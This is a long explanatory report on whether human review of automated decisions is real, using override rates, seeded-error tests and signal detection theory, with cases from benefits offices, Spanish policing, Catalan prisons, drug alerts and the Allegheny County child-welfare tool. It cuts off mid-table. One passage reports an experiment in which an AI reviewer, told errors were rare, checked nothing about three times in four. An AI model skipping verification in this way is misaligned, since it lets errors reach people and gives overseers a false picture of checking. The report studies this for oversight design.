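# Override rates and seeded errors as evidence that human review is real

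## What it means to review an automated decision

Human review of an automated decision means that a person (the reviewer) has to approve, change or reject what a computer system proposes (its output) before it takes effect. The purpose is to have someone who may notice when the system is wrong, as it sometimes will be. Welfare offices, hospitals, employers and immigration authorities work this way, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) report in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

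Suppose software in a benefits office recommends whether to pay each claim, and over a year a caseworker approves 99 of every 100 recommendations. An outside auditor has to decide from the approval log whether the caseworker checks the claims. The software may be right 99 times in 100, and the caseworker may be carefully catching the one error. Or the software may be wrong 10 times in 100, and the caseworker may be clicking "approve" without checking, opening a file only when a claimant complains. Both cases could produce the same approval rate, so the auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

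### The steps of a review and the traces they leave

A review starts when the system's output arrives on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer looks at evidence, such as a claim form, a scan or a CV, and judges whether the output is right. The reviewer then approves the output or overrides it. An override is any decision to change or reject what the system proposed. Finally, a person or a system records the review.

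Logs usually record when a case reached the reviewer and what the reviewer decided, but little about the checking in between. Some software also logs which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, but this shows only that a file was on screen. The reviewer's own judgment goes unrecorded unless the organisation requires the reviewer to write it down before seeing the system's output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, recommends this. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes radiology workflows that encourage clinicians to do it. The EDPS supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, and its paper offers practical advice without claiming to interpret the law.

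Review records often contain little about why a reviewer accepted a recommendation, which is information an auditor needs. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends migrants' cases to staff for action. Training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International indicate that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one (*Automating the hostile environment*, 2024). Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In an August 2025 complaint, reported by Computer Weekly, the group described such features as "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office disagrees with the general picture. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting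 them, and that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation where the action is not appropriate. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepts that account, but it concerned a freedom of information dispute in which the quality of the reviews was not at issue. Both accounts could be true, since staff may be free to reject recommendations and still give no reasons when they accept them.

A reviewer's decision can also differ from their judgment. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in such an office could read the file, conclude that the category was wrong, and approve it anyway, leaving the same log entry as an adviser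 who had read nothing.

Even a willing reviewer can fail before reaching a judgment. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) split the looking stage into three conditions: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and the reviewer must interpret it correctly. A caseworker who never receives the claimant's medical letter cannot catch an error that only the letter reveals, however long they keep the file open.

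### The four possible results

An output is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either approves it or overrides it. That gives four results.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Wrong output missed | Wrong output caught |
| **Output is correct** | Correct output approved | Correct output overridden |

An approval log records only the columns of this table, which show whether the reviewer approved or overrode each output. The rows show whether the output was correct, and to fill them in, someone must check the outputs independently of both the system and the reviewer.

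Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong, and two caseworkers each review the full set. Each overrides ten, so each has approved 99 in 100. All ten of the first caseworker's overrides fall on wrong proposals, and 40 wrong decisions go out. The second caseworker's ten all fall on correct proposals. Since the choice is only whether to pay, every one of those overrides creates a new error, and 60 wrong decisions go out where the software alone would have produced 50. (Where more than two answers are possible there is a further wrinkle, since a reviewer can rightly reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong one.)

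This way of sorting results comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones and their readiness to override when in doubt. If a manager tells the caseworkers to override more, they will probably catch more wrong proposals and also overturn more correct ones, without necessarily getting better at telling the two apart. The next section explains how this affects the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers override.

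### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and how to test for them

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without assessing them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, published in March 2026 as part of its work on automated recruitment, gives an example. A hiring tool scores candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review all the scores starts with the greens, gets to some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicked to reject each candidate. The same manager may have reviewed the greens properly. An average over all candidates would hide the fact that some received a real review and others did not.

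Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. The definition covers omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine failed to flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act refers to enabling overseers to "remain aware" of it, which does not mean they will be free of it.

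Rubber-stamping and automation bias look the same in a log, but automation bias can affect even a reviewer who is examining each case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, since the product was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, but the effect is large enough that its direction is hard to dispute.

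This distinction affects which remedy is likely to work. More time may help a caseworker who has been approving files without reading them, but it is less clear that it would help a radiologist already swayed by a confident but wrong suggestion. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that two standard proposals, training and confidence scores, have shown inconsistent benefits.

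To find out how often a reviewer misses wrong outputs, a tester needs cases whose correct answer is already known. One method is to seed errors, which means placing outputs known to be wrong among real cases and checking whether the reviewer catches them. Airports do this with software that inserts stored images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real baggage. In the benefits office, the auditor could slip in 50 claims with wrong proposals attached and count how many the caseworker overrides. That count would fill the top row of the table above. To fill the bottom row, the auditor would also need a sample of correct proposals and a count of how many the caseworker overrides.

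In a blind test, the reviewer cannot tell test cases from real ones. Without blinding, the auditor learns what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested, which may differ from what they do in routine work. Reviewers may know that tests occur, as long as they cannot tell which cases are tests.

### Present, attentive, useful

When an organisation says that "a human reviews every decision", it tends to conflate three questions: whether a person was present, whether that person paid attention, and whether their attention improved the decisions. Each question needs separate evidence, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

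A reviewer's presence is the easiest part of review to document, since a job title and a login are enough, and it remains even when the rest of the review is gone. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes what happens when there is more to review than reviewers can handle. They approve in batches or go by the applicant's reputation instead of the content. Approvals continue, throughput looks normal, and the institution appears from outside to function. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where the reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently.

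Attention is harder to establish, and evidence from American bail decisions suggests that it does not guarantee good review. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared judges' overrides of a risk algorithm with what the algorithm alone would have done. A judge who overrides a recommendation has not simply accepted it, yet 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The working-paper version adds that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An auditor who treated frequent overrides as a sign of good review would therefore have approved of many judges whose overrides made decisions worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the same warning more generally and asks for qualitative review of cases alongside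 any correction rate.

The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a procedural formality. It defines "effective" oversight separately, as involvement with a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues use the two words as synonyms, and in practice they differ little. The ICO's description of meaningful involvement depends on whether the person has real influence over the decision and gives it real consideration. A diligent reviewer whose overrides are no better than chance could therefore meet the ICO's description but not the EDPS's definition.

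Under the EDPS's standard, improvement can be judged only by comparing many reviewed decisions with what the system would have produced alone, because a reviewer may be right in a single case by luck. Someone refused a benefit might reasonably want a person to consider their claim, whatever the effect on the office's average accuracy. But when an organisation offers its reviewers as a safeguard against the system's errors, improvement is the right measure.

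### Who needs the answer, and who takes the blame

Regulators need to know whether human review is real because legal duties can depend on it. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed that their hiring tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions in practice. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. Courts face a similar question when someone challenges a decision on the grounds that a machine made it. Langer and colleagues describe the choice auditors face between checklists and empirical tests. A checklist can inexpensively confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has been trained, but only an empirical test, which takes money and expertise, can establish whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them.

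The organisation that deploys the system also has reason to check that human review works, because managers who assume that reviewers will catch the software's errors may test the software less. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to do so.

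Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review while working under targets that rewarded volume.

Reviewers also have a stake, because having their names in the approval log makes them easy to blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. American accident investigators faulted the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber's design did too little to keep the driver engaged. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, discusses the case as an example of a "moral crumple zone", a term taken from the part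 of a car that absorbs the impact. It describes the same risk for social workers who use predictive software, who face blame for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Working conditions can make errors hard for anyone to catch. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The EDPS argues that after a missed alert, investigators should ask why the system let alerts pile up before they ask why the operator did not act. An auditor who finds that the benefits caseworker missed most of the seeded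 errors would likewise want to know how many claims an hour the office expected.

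## What an override rate can and cannot show

The override rate (r) is easy to compute from numbers already in the approval log. If an office reviewed 10,000 of its software's recommendations on benefit claims last year and overrode 100, its override rate is 1%. The meaning of that 1% depends almost entirely on how many recommendations were wrong, which the log does not record.

### The formula

An override can fall on a wrong output or on a correct one. Wrong outputs make up a share e of the total (the system error rate), and reviewers override a share c of them (the catch rate). Errors that reviewers catch therefore make up e × c of all outputs. Correct outputs make up the remaining 1 − e, and reviewers override a share f of those (the false-override rate), which adds (1 − e) × f. Together:

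r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time, and the caseworkers catch 60% of its errors but also overturn 1% of its correct recommendations. Then the override rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 3.95%, and nearly a quarter of the overrides are mistakes.

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Infected people correspond to wrong outputs, and positive results to overrides. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health study in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. Using those figures in the equation lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%, so more than half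 of the positive results may have been false. That estimate is itself imprecise, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. An auditor has the same difficulty with an override rate of 1%, where a small uncertainty about f can matter more than everything else in the equation.

The epidemiologists could correct their figure because someone had tried the test on people whose infection status was known. An auditor who has only the approval log knows r but has no measurements of how the caseworker performs on cases whose correct decision is known.

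### Three offices with the same rate

The equation has many solutions because only one of its four numbers is known. Here are three offices that each reviewed 10,000 recommendations and overrode 100.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | 100 (e = 1%) | 100 (c = 100%) | 0 (f = 0) | 0 |
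| **Office B** | 1,000 (e = 10%) | 100 (c = 10%) | 0 (f = 0) | 900 |
| **Office C** | 0 (e = 0) | None to catch | 100 (f = 1%) | 100 |

Office A's reviewers are perfect, Office B's miss nine errors in ten, and Office C would do better with no reviewers. An office could also have a mixture of good and bad overrides, for example if its reviewers caught 50 of 200 errors and overturned 50 correct recommendations.

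The override rate r rules out some combinations of c and f, because it is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. Edwards and colleagues note that if 30% of people test positive, and the test wrongly flags fewer than 30% of healthy people, it must detect at least 30% of sick people. At an override rate of 1%, the same reasoning shows only that a reviewer who overturns fewer than 1% of correct outputs catches at least 1% of wrong ones. A caseworker who overrode the software on every hundredth file without opening it would also have a rate of 1%, however often the software was wrong.

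Checking the 100 overridden files would expose Office C, where every override was a mistake. It would not separate Office A from Office B, because every override in both was justified. They differ in their 9,900 approvals, of which none are wrong in Office A and 900 are wrong in Office B. In epidemiology, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* similarly defines one measure for how often a positive result is right and another for how often a negative result is right.

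Checking approvals need not take long. If an auditor re-examined a random sample of 50 of Office B's approvals, the chance of finding no errors would be under 1%. Rarer errors would require a larger sample. If only one approval in 100 were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 60% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements in this way and having reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.

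### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

A low override rate may well be good news. A system worth deploying should rarely need correcting, and its developers can learn from the mistakes that overrides reveal. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of errors and overturn 0.1% of correct recommendations. If the developers cut the system's error rate from 5% to 1%, the override rate drops from 4.1% to 0.9%, even though the caseworkers are just as careful as before.

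Now suppose the software stays wrong 5% of the time but the caseworkers tire and catch only 16% of its errors. The override rate again drops from 4.1% to 0.9%, but claimants are worse off. The caseworkers now miss 420 errors per 10,000 claims, up from 100, whereas better software would have reduced that number to 20.

Learning from overrides also has a limit, because developers see only the errors that reviewers caught. If the developers' fixes mostly remove the kinds of error that people notice, the remaining errors will be the kinds people overlook. The override rate could then fall towards zero while as many errors get past review as before.

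Researchers who study reviewers can still find it hard to tell agreement from inattention. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, had 78 professional annotators mark faces in videos for blurring. Two-thirds of them started from boxes drawn by an AI. The boxes were good enough that the researchers could not easily tell whether annotators were happy with them or were not trying to improve them. The groups that used the AI produced fewer very poor results than the group that worked by hand, but more once the researchers took the AI away. Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI had kept some weak annotators' work above their own standard.

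There is also evidence that people pay less attention when a system is better. In the experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone, using applicants whose real test scores were on file. Some recruiters had help from an AI they knew was right about 85% of the time, and others from one they knew was right about 75% of the time. Those with the better AI spent less time on the applications, more often selected whomever it recommended, and made less accurate decisions. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. These were one-hour jobs with error rates far above 1%, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a benefits office, but the explanation could. In Dell'Acqua's model, people check for themselves only when their remaining doubt about the AI's answer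 justifies the effort, and a more accurate AI leaves less doubt.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) similarly found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. In a review setting, less effort would tend to lower the catch rate and overconfidence would tend to raise the false-override rate, so the override rate could stay level even as both of these rates got worse.

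Reviewers may check less because they expect few errors, not because they are lazy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the harm of a missed error. It tests part of the model on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking everything took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes out of 600). Nine lookups caught every planted error, but when the instructions put the error rate at 2%, the AI reviewer checked nothing about three times in four. If a reviewer followed the arithmetic exactly, they would catch every error from a system that was wrong 5% of the time but miss every error from one that was wrong 2% of the time, so switching to the more accurate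 system would let more errors through.

Even a reviewer who keeps trying may do worse as errors become rarer, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that it can make highly accurate output more expensive to verify, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. An override rate can therefore fall both because the software has improved and because reviewers have stopped looking, and it then falls further than it would from either change alone.

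### What an independent error estimate adds

The override rate becomes much more useful when the auditor has an estimate of e that does not depend on the reviewers. The number of false overrides cannot be less than zero, so e·c cannot be larger than r. Dividing both by e gives an upper limit on the catch rate:

c ≤ r / e

Suppose an auditor draws 500 of the software's recommendations at random, as they stood before review, and asks experts to decide the claims afresh. The experts find 20 of them wrong, which puts e at about 4%. If the office's override rate is 1%, then 10,000 claims would include about 400 errors and only 100 overrides, so the caseworkers catch at most a quarter of the errors. With a sample of 500, e could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2.6% to 6.1%, but even at the low end the caseworkers miss about three errors in five.

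This limit is generous to the caseworkers, because it assumes that every override corrected an error. The auditor can tighten it by checking the overrides too. If only 60 of the 100 were justified, the caseworkers caught 60 of about 400 errors, a catch rate of 15%, and overturned 40 of about 9,600 correct recommendations, a false-override rate of 0.4%. The log and two rounds of checking have now supplied estimates of all three unknowns. (Seeded errors are another way to measure c, and a later section covers them.)

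If the override rate r is larger than the error rate e, the limit on the catch rate is above 100% and so has no effect. But reviewers must then be overturning some correct outputs. With 50 errors and 100 overrides, at least 50 of the overrides must have been mistakes.

All of this depends on a sound estimate of e. Edwards and colleagues warn that validation figures must be transportable, meaning that they must hold for the cases in question. A vendor's accuracy score on its own test data may not hold for the claims that reach a particular office. Complaints are a poor substitute because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes, people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. Upheld complaints give at best a minimum for the errors that reviewers missed. Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before unfairness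 can be assessed. Two auditors with different standards could find different error rates in the same files.

An override rate of exactly zero is, on its own, weak evidence that review is failing. It means that reviewers overturned no correct outputs, and that either there were no errors or the reviewers caught none of them. Even the most careful reviewers would approve 10,000 outputs in a row if all of them were correct. The zero rate is much stronger evidence if the auditor knows that about 1% of those outputs were wrong, because reviewers then missed roughly 100 errors. Even a reviewer who caught only one error in 20 would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of them.

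A short run of approvals is weaker evidence. At the same error rate, 300 claims would contain about three errors, and a reviewer who normally catches half of all errors would still record no overrides more than a fifth of the time.

### Breaking the rate down

Comparisons within the log can help even without an estimate of e, if there is reason to think the error rate is the same on both sides. If an office assigns claims at random, every caseworker faces roughly the same share of wrong recommendations, so large differences between their override rates must come from the caseworkers. The comparison does not show which caseworker is right, because someone who overrides 3% may be unusually careful or may just distrust computers.

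Override rates can also be compared across a shift. If claims arrive in no particular order and a caseworker overrides 2% of them in the morning but 0.3% in the last hour, the drop probably reflects a change in the caseworker's reviewing rather than in the software's accuracy. Differences based on only a few overrides may be due to chance, however. When 20 caseworkers make 100 overrides between them, the average is five each, but chance alone could easily produce individual counts from one to ten.

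An auditor can also compare override rates before and after a change to the software. If an update introduces a fault that doubles the number of errors and the override rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably not noticed. A sharp rise is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be briefly more alert after a well-known mistake even if the software has not changed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, several participants said they checked later tasks more carefully after learning of a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived.

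Breaking the rate down by type of case matters because an average can hide a group of cases that nobody reads. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 claims are in English and 2,000 are in languages that the caseworkers cannot read. They review the English claims and override 100 of them, but approve the other 2,000 unread. The overall rate is still 1%, but a fifth of the claimants have had no review. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the EU's rules about solely automated decisions, calls this "selective automation on subsets of data subjects". The hiring manager in the ICO's example did the same with the candidates scored red.

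The direction of the errors matters too. Benefits software can refuse people who qualify or pay people who do not. If caseworkers correct only wrong refusals, the reason may be that claimants complain about being refused but not about being paid. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how an AI's recommendation can also skew review less visibly, by changing how much evidence people consider sufficient. This can change the kind of error they make without showing up in ordinary performance figures. An auditor has some chance of noticing lopsided review by counting overrides of refusals and of payments separately, and by sampling the recommendations of each kind that caseworkers approved.

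### Why a high rate is not proof either

Overrides can make decisions worse, as they did for most of the American bail judges described earlier. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds the same tendency among laypeople and public servants. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* identifies too little trust in the system and too much confidence in one's own ability as likely reasons.

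A reviewer can also override more often without getting better at spotting errors. Langer and colleagues take this distinction between the ability to spot errors (sensitivity) and the readiness to override (response bias) from signal detection theory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that check recommendations. It describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and response bias as where the overseer draws the line between them.

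In the standard version of the theory, the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output is. These impressions follow one bell curve for correct outputs and another, centered at a higher level of suspicion, for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides an output when the impression passes a certain threshold. Suppose the curves are two standard deviations apart, which makes the reviewer far better than guessing, and the software is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. The table shows what happens when the threshold moves but the reviewer's ability stays the same.

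| Reviewer's threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overrides only when almost certain** | 10 | 5 | 0.15% | 95 |
| **Overrides on strong suspicion** | 27 | 46 | 0.73% | 119 |
| **Overrides on moderate suspicion** | 62 | 441 | 5.03% | 479 |

The software alone would have produced 100 wrong decisions. A reviewer who overrides about 5% of its outputs catches most of these errors but leaves the office with nearly five times as many wrong decisions, because there are so many correct outputs to overturn by mistake. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, this reviewer should hardly ever override, and even then will improve the results only slightly. That supports the hopeful reading of a low override rate. More frequent overrides make sense if a missed error does much more harm than a needless override, or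 if an override only sends the file to a second caseworker.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles collected data on overrides in self-driving cars and then lost confidence in them. From 2014 it required companies testing the cars to report "disengagements", in which the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The reports for the year to November 2025 covered more than 9 million miles of driving. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024; ADS stands for automated driving systems), human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them "out of an abundance of caution".

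In 2026 the California DMV dropped the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a takeover only when the test driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Commenters had argued for the change partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers, but the reasoning is still sound. The narrower measure removes many of the false overrides. It still cannot count failures that the driver did not respond to, so a company with inattentive drivers could report a low number.

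### Targets for the rate

An office can meet a minimum override rate without reviewing claims more carefully. If a regulator worried about rubber-stamping required a rate of 2%, an office at 1% would need another 100 overrides for every 10,000 claims. Finding 100 more errors takes real work, and is impossible if the software made only 100 errors in total and the caseworkers have already caught them. It is much easier to overturn 100 correct recommendations, which would harm people, or to change details that make no difference to the claimants.

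A maximum override rate creates the opposite incentive, because a reviewer who is unsure and close to the limit has a reason to approve. California's disengagement reports set no maximum, but a company that told its drivers to take over early would have looked worse in them than one that told its drivers to wait. Quotas for cases handled can also discourage overrides. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets among the pressures on oversight because they reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An auditor can still treat an unexpected override rate as a reason to open the files, but the rate will be more informative if nobody's bonus depends on it.

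## Override rates on record and what moved them

Published override rates range from under 1% to more than half. The systems differed in accuracy and the reviewers differed in diligence, but the people reporting the rates also counted different things.

| Setting | Outputs under review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Polish job centres, from 2014** | Support categories for unemployed people | Under 1% |
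| **Spanish police, 2014 study** | Risk levels for women reporting violence by a partner | About 5% |
| **Catalan prisons, about 2021** | Risk ratings for prisoners | 5% or less |
| **Child-welfare hotline, Allegheny County, US, 2016–17** | Calls that software marked for mandatory investigation | 34% |
| **New Mexico prisons, 2024 report** | Custody levels for prisoners | About 45% |
| **US outpatient prescribing, 2014 study** | Drug-safety alerts | 53% |

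The first three rates came without any check of whether the overrides were right, but researchers have checked at least some of the overrides behind the other three.

### Low rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Staff at Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the total put the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of unemployed people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third.

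Advisers could change the profile, but the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Some managers discouraged changes, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that advisers agreed with the software. Outsiders could not easily find out how often the software was wrong. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to such algorithms makes their credibility hard to assess. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the people profiled had no right of appeal. Wrong profiles were therefore less likely to come to light.

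When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner, police ask her a set of questions, and a system called VioGén turns her answers into a risk level that determines what protection she gets. Officers can raise the level by hand, but they reportedly leave it unchanged 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study. The same percentage appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, and in a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC News. People still quote the figure to describe Spanish policing, but it may be more than a decade old.

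Reports of later harm give some idea of the mistaken ratings that officers accepted. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a New York Times investigation which found that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those rated at low risk, had reported being harmed again. In 2022, police in Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later.

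Those percentages do not show how many ratings an attentive officer would have raised, because some women will suffer further violence even when their low rating was reasonable. To find out, an auditor would have to check the files for signs of danger that the score had missed. The Spanish government has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm and has not released comprehensive data on its effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of the same investigation. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, defends officers' reliance on it. He told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces the biases in their judgment.

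In Catalonia, prison staff interview each prisoner every six months and enter their findings into RisCanvi, which rates the risk of outcomes such as reoffending as low, medium or high. About 100 of RisCanvi's 750 daily users are "validators", who decide whether to accept the rating. Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department estimated that validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Some of this agreement may arise because prison staff supply the answers that the algorithm scores. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may answer in ways that produce a high rating.

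An official report from 2014 found that RisCanvi had rated 77% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. Because relatively few reoffended, 82% of the medium and high ratings were false alarms. According to Eticas, the data covered only 410 prisoners, all on temporary release in 2010, and developers have changed the tool since.

A second audit, by the Spanish firm Dribia, used justice department data from 2015 to 2020. It found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but found that the algorithm failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend (Euronews, 2024). An auditor could start with that group. If validators were correcting the tool where it was weakest, they should have raised these prisoners' ratings unusually often.

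The 95% also leaves out prisoners who had no current rating to accept. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not done one or because it had expired.

### Drug alerts, which doctors often dismiss

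Prescribing software warns doctors about hazards such as allergies, drug interactions and doses too high for weak kidneys. To override an alert is to prescribe the drug anyway. In a 2014 study of American outpatient prescribing, Nanji, Slight and colleagues found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. The alerts came from about 2 million medication orders, so there were roughly four overrides for every 100 orders. Either figure could be called the override rate, so a rate means little without its denominator.

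The researchers then read the patient records behind 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate. The proportion ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. If the 600 were typical, doctors rightly dismissed about 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed about 25. The 28 reflect badly on the software, while the 25 reflect badly on the doctors or on what a stream of poor alerts does to their attention. A hospital that tried to reduce all overrides would discourage the appropriate ones too. It would do better to remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors override the kidney ones.

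### The Allegheny County fault

The most informative field evidence on whether reviewers catch errors came from an accident. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave a new risk tool to the child-welfare hotline staff who decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. The tool uses public records on the people involved to give each child two scores from 1 to 20, one for the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home and one for the chance of another call to the hotline. The screen shows the highest score that any child receives. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

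Some of the scores were wrong. Database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, so the tool scored some families as if they lacked part of their history. Other information, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, changed as cases developed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared it with what staff had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and others where staff had no choice, leaving 11,802 calls. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some mandatory labels had appeared by mistake and others were missing.

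The staff paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received a mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, although the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. The next table shows how they responded to correct and incorrect scores.

| What the screen showed | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
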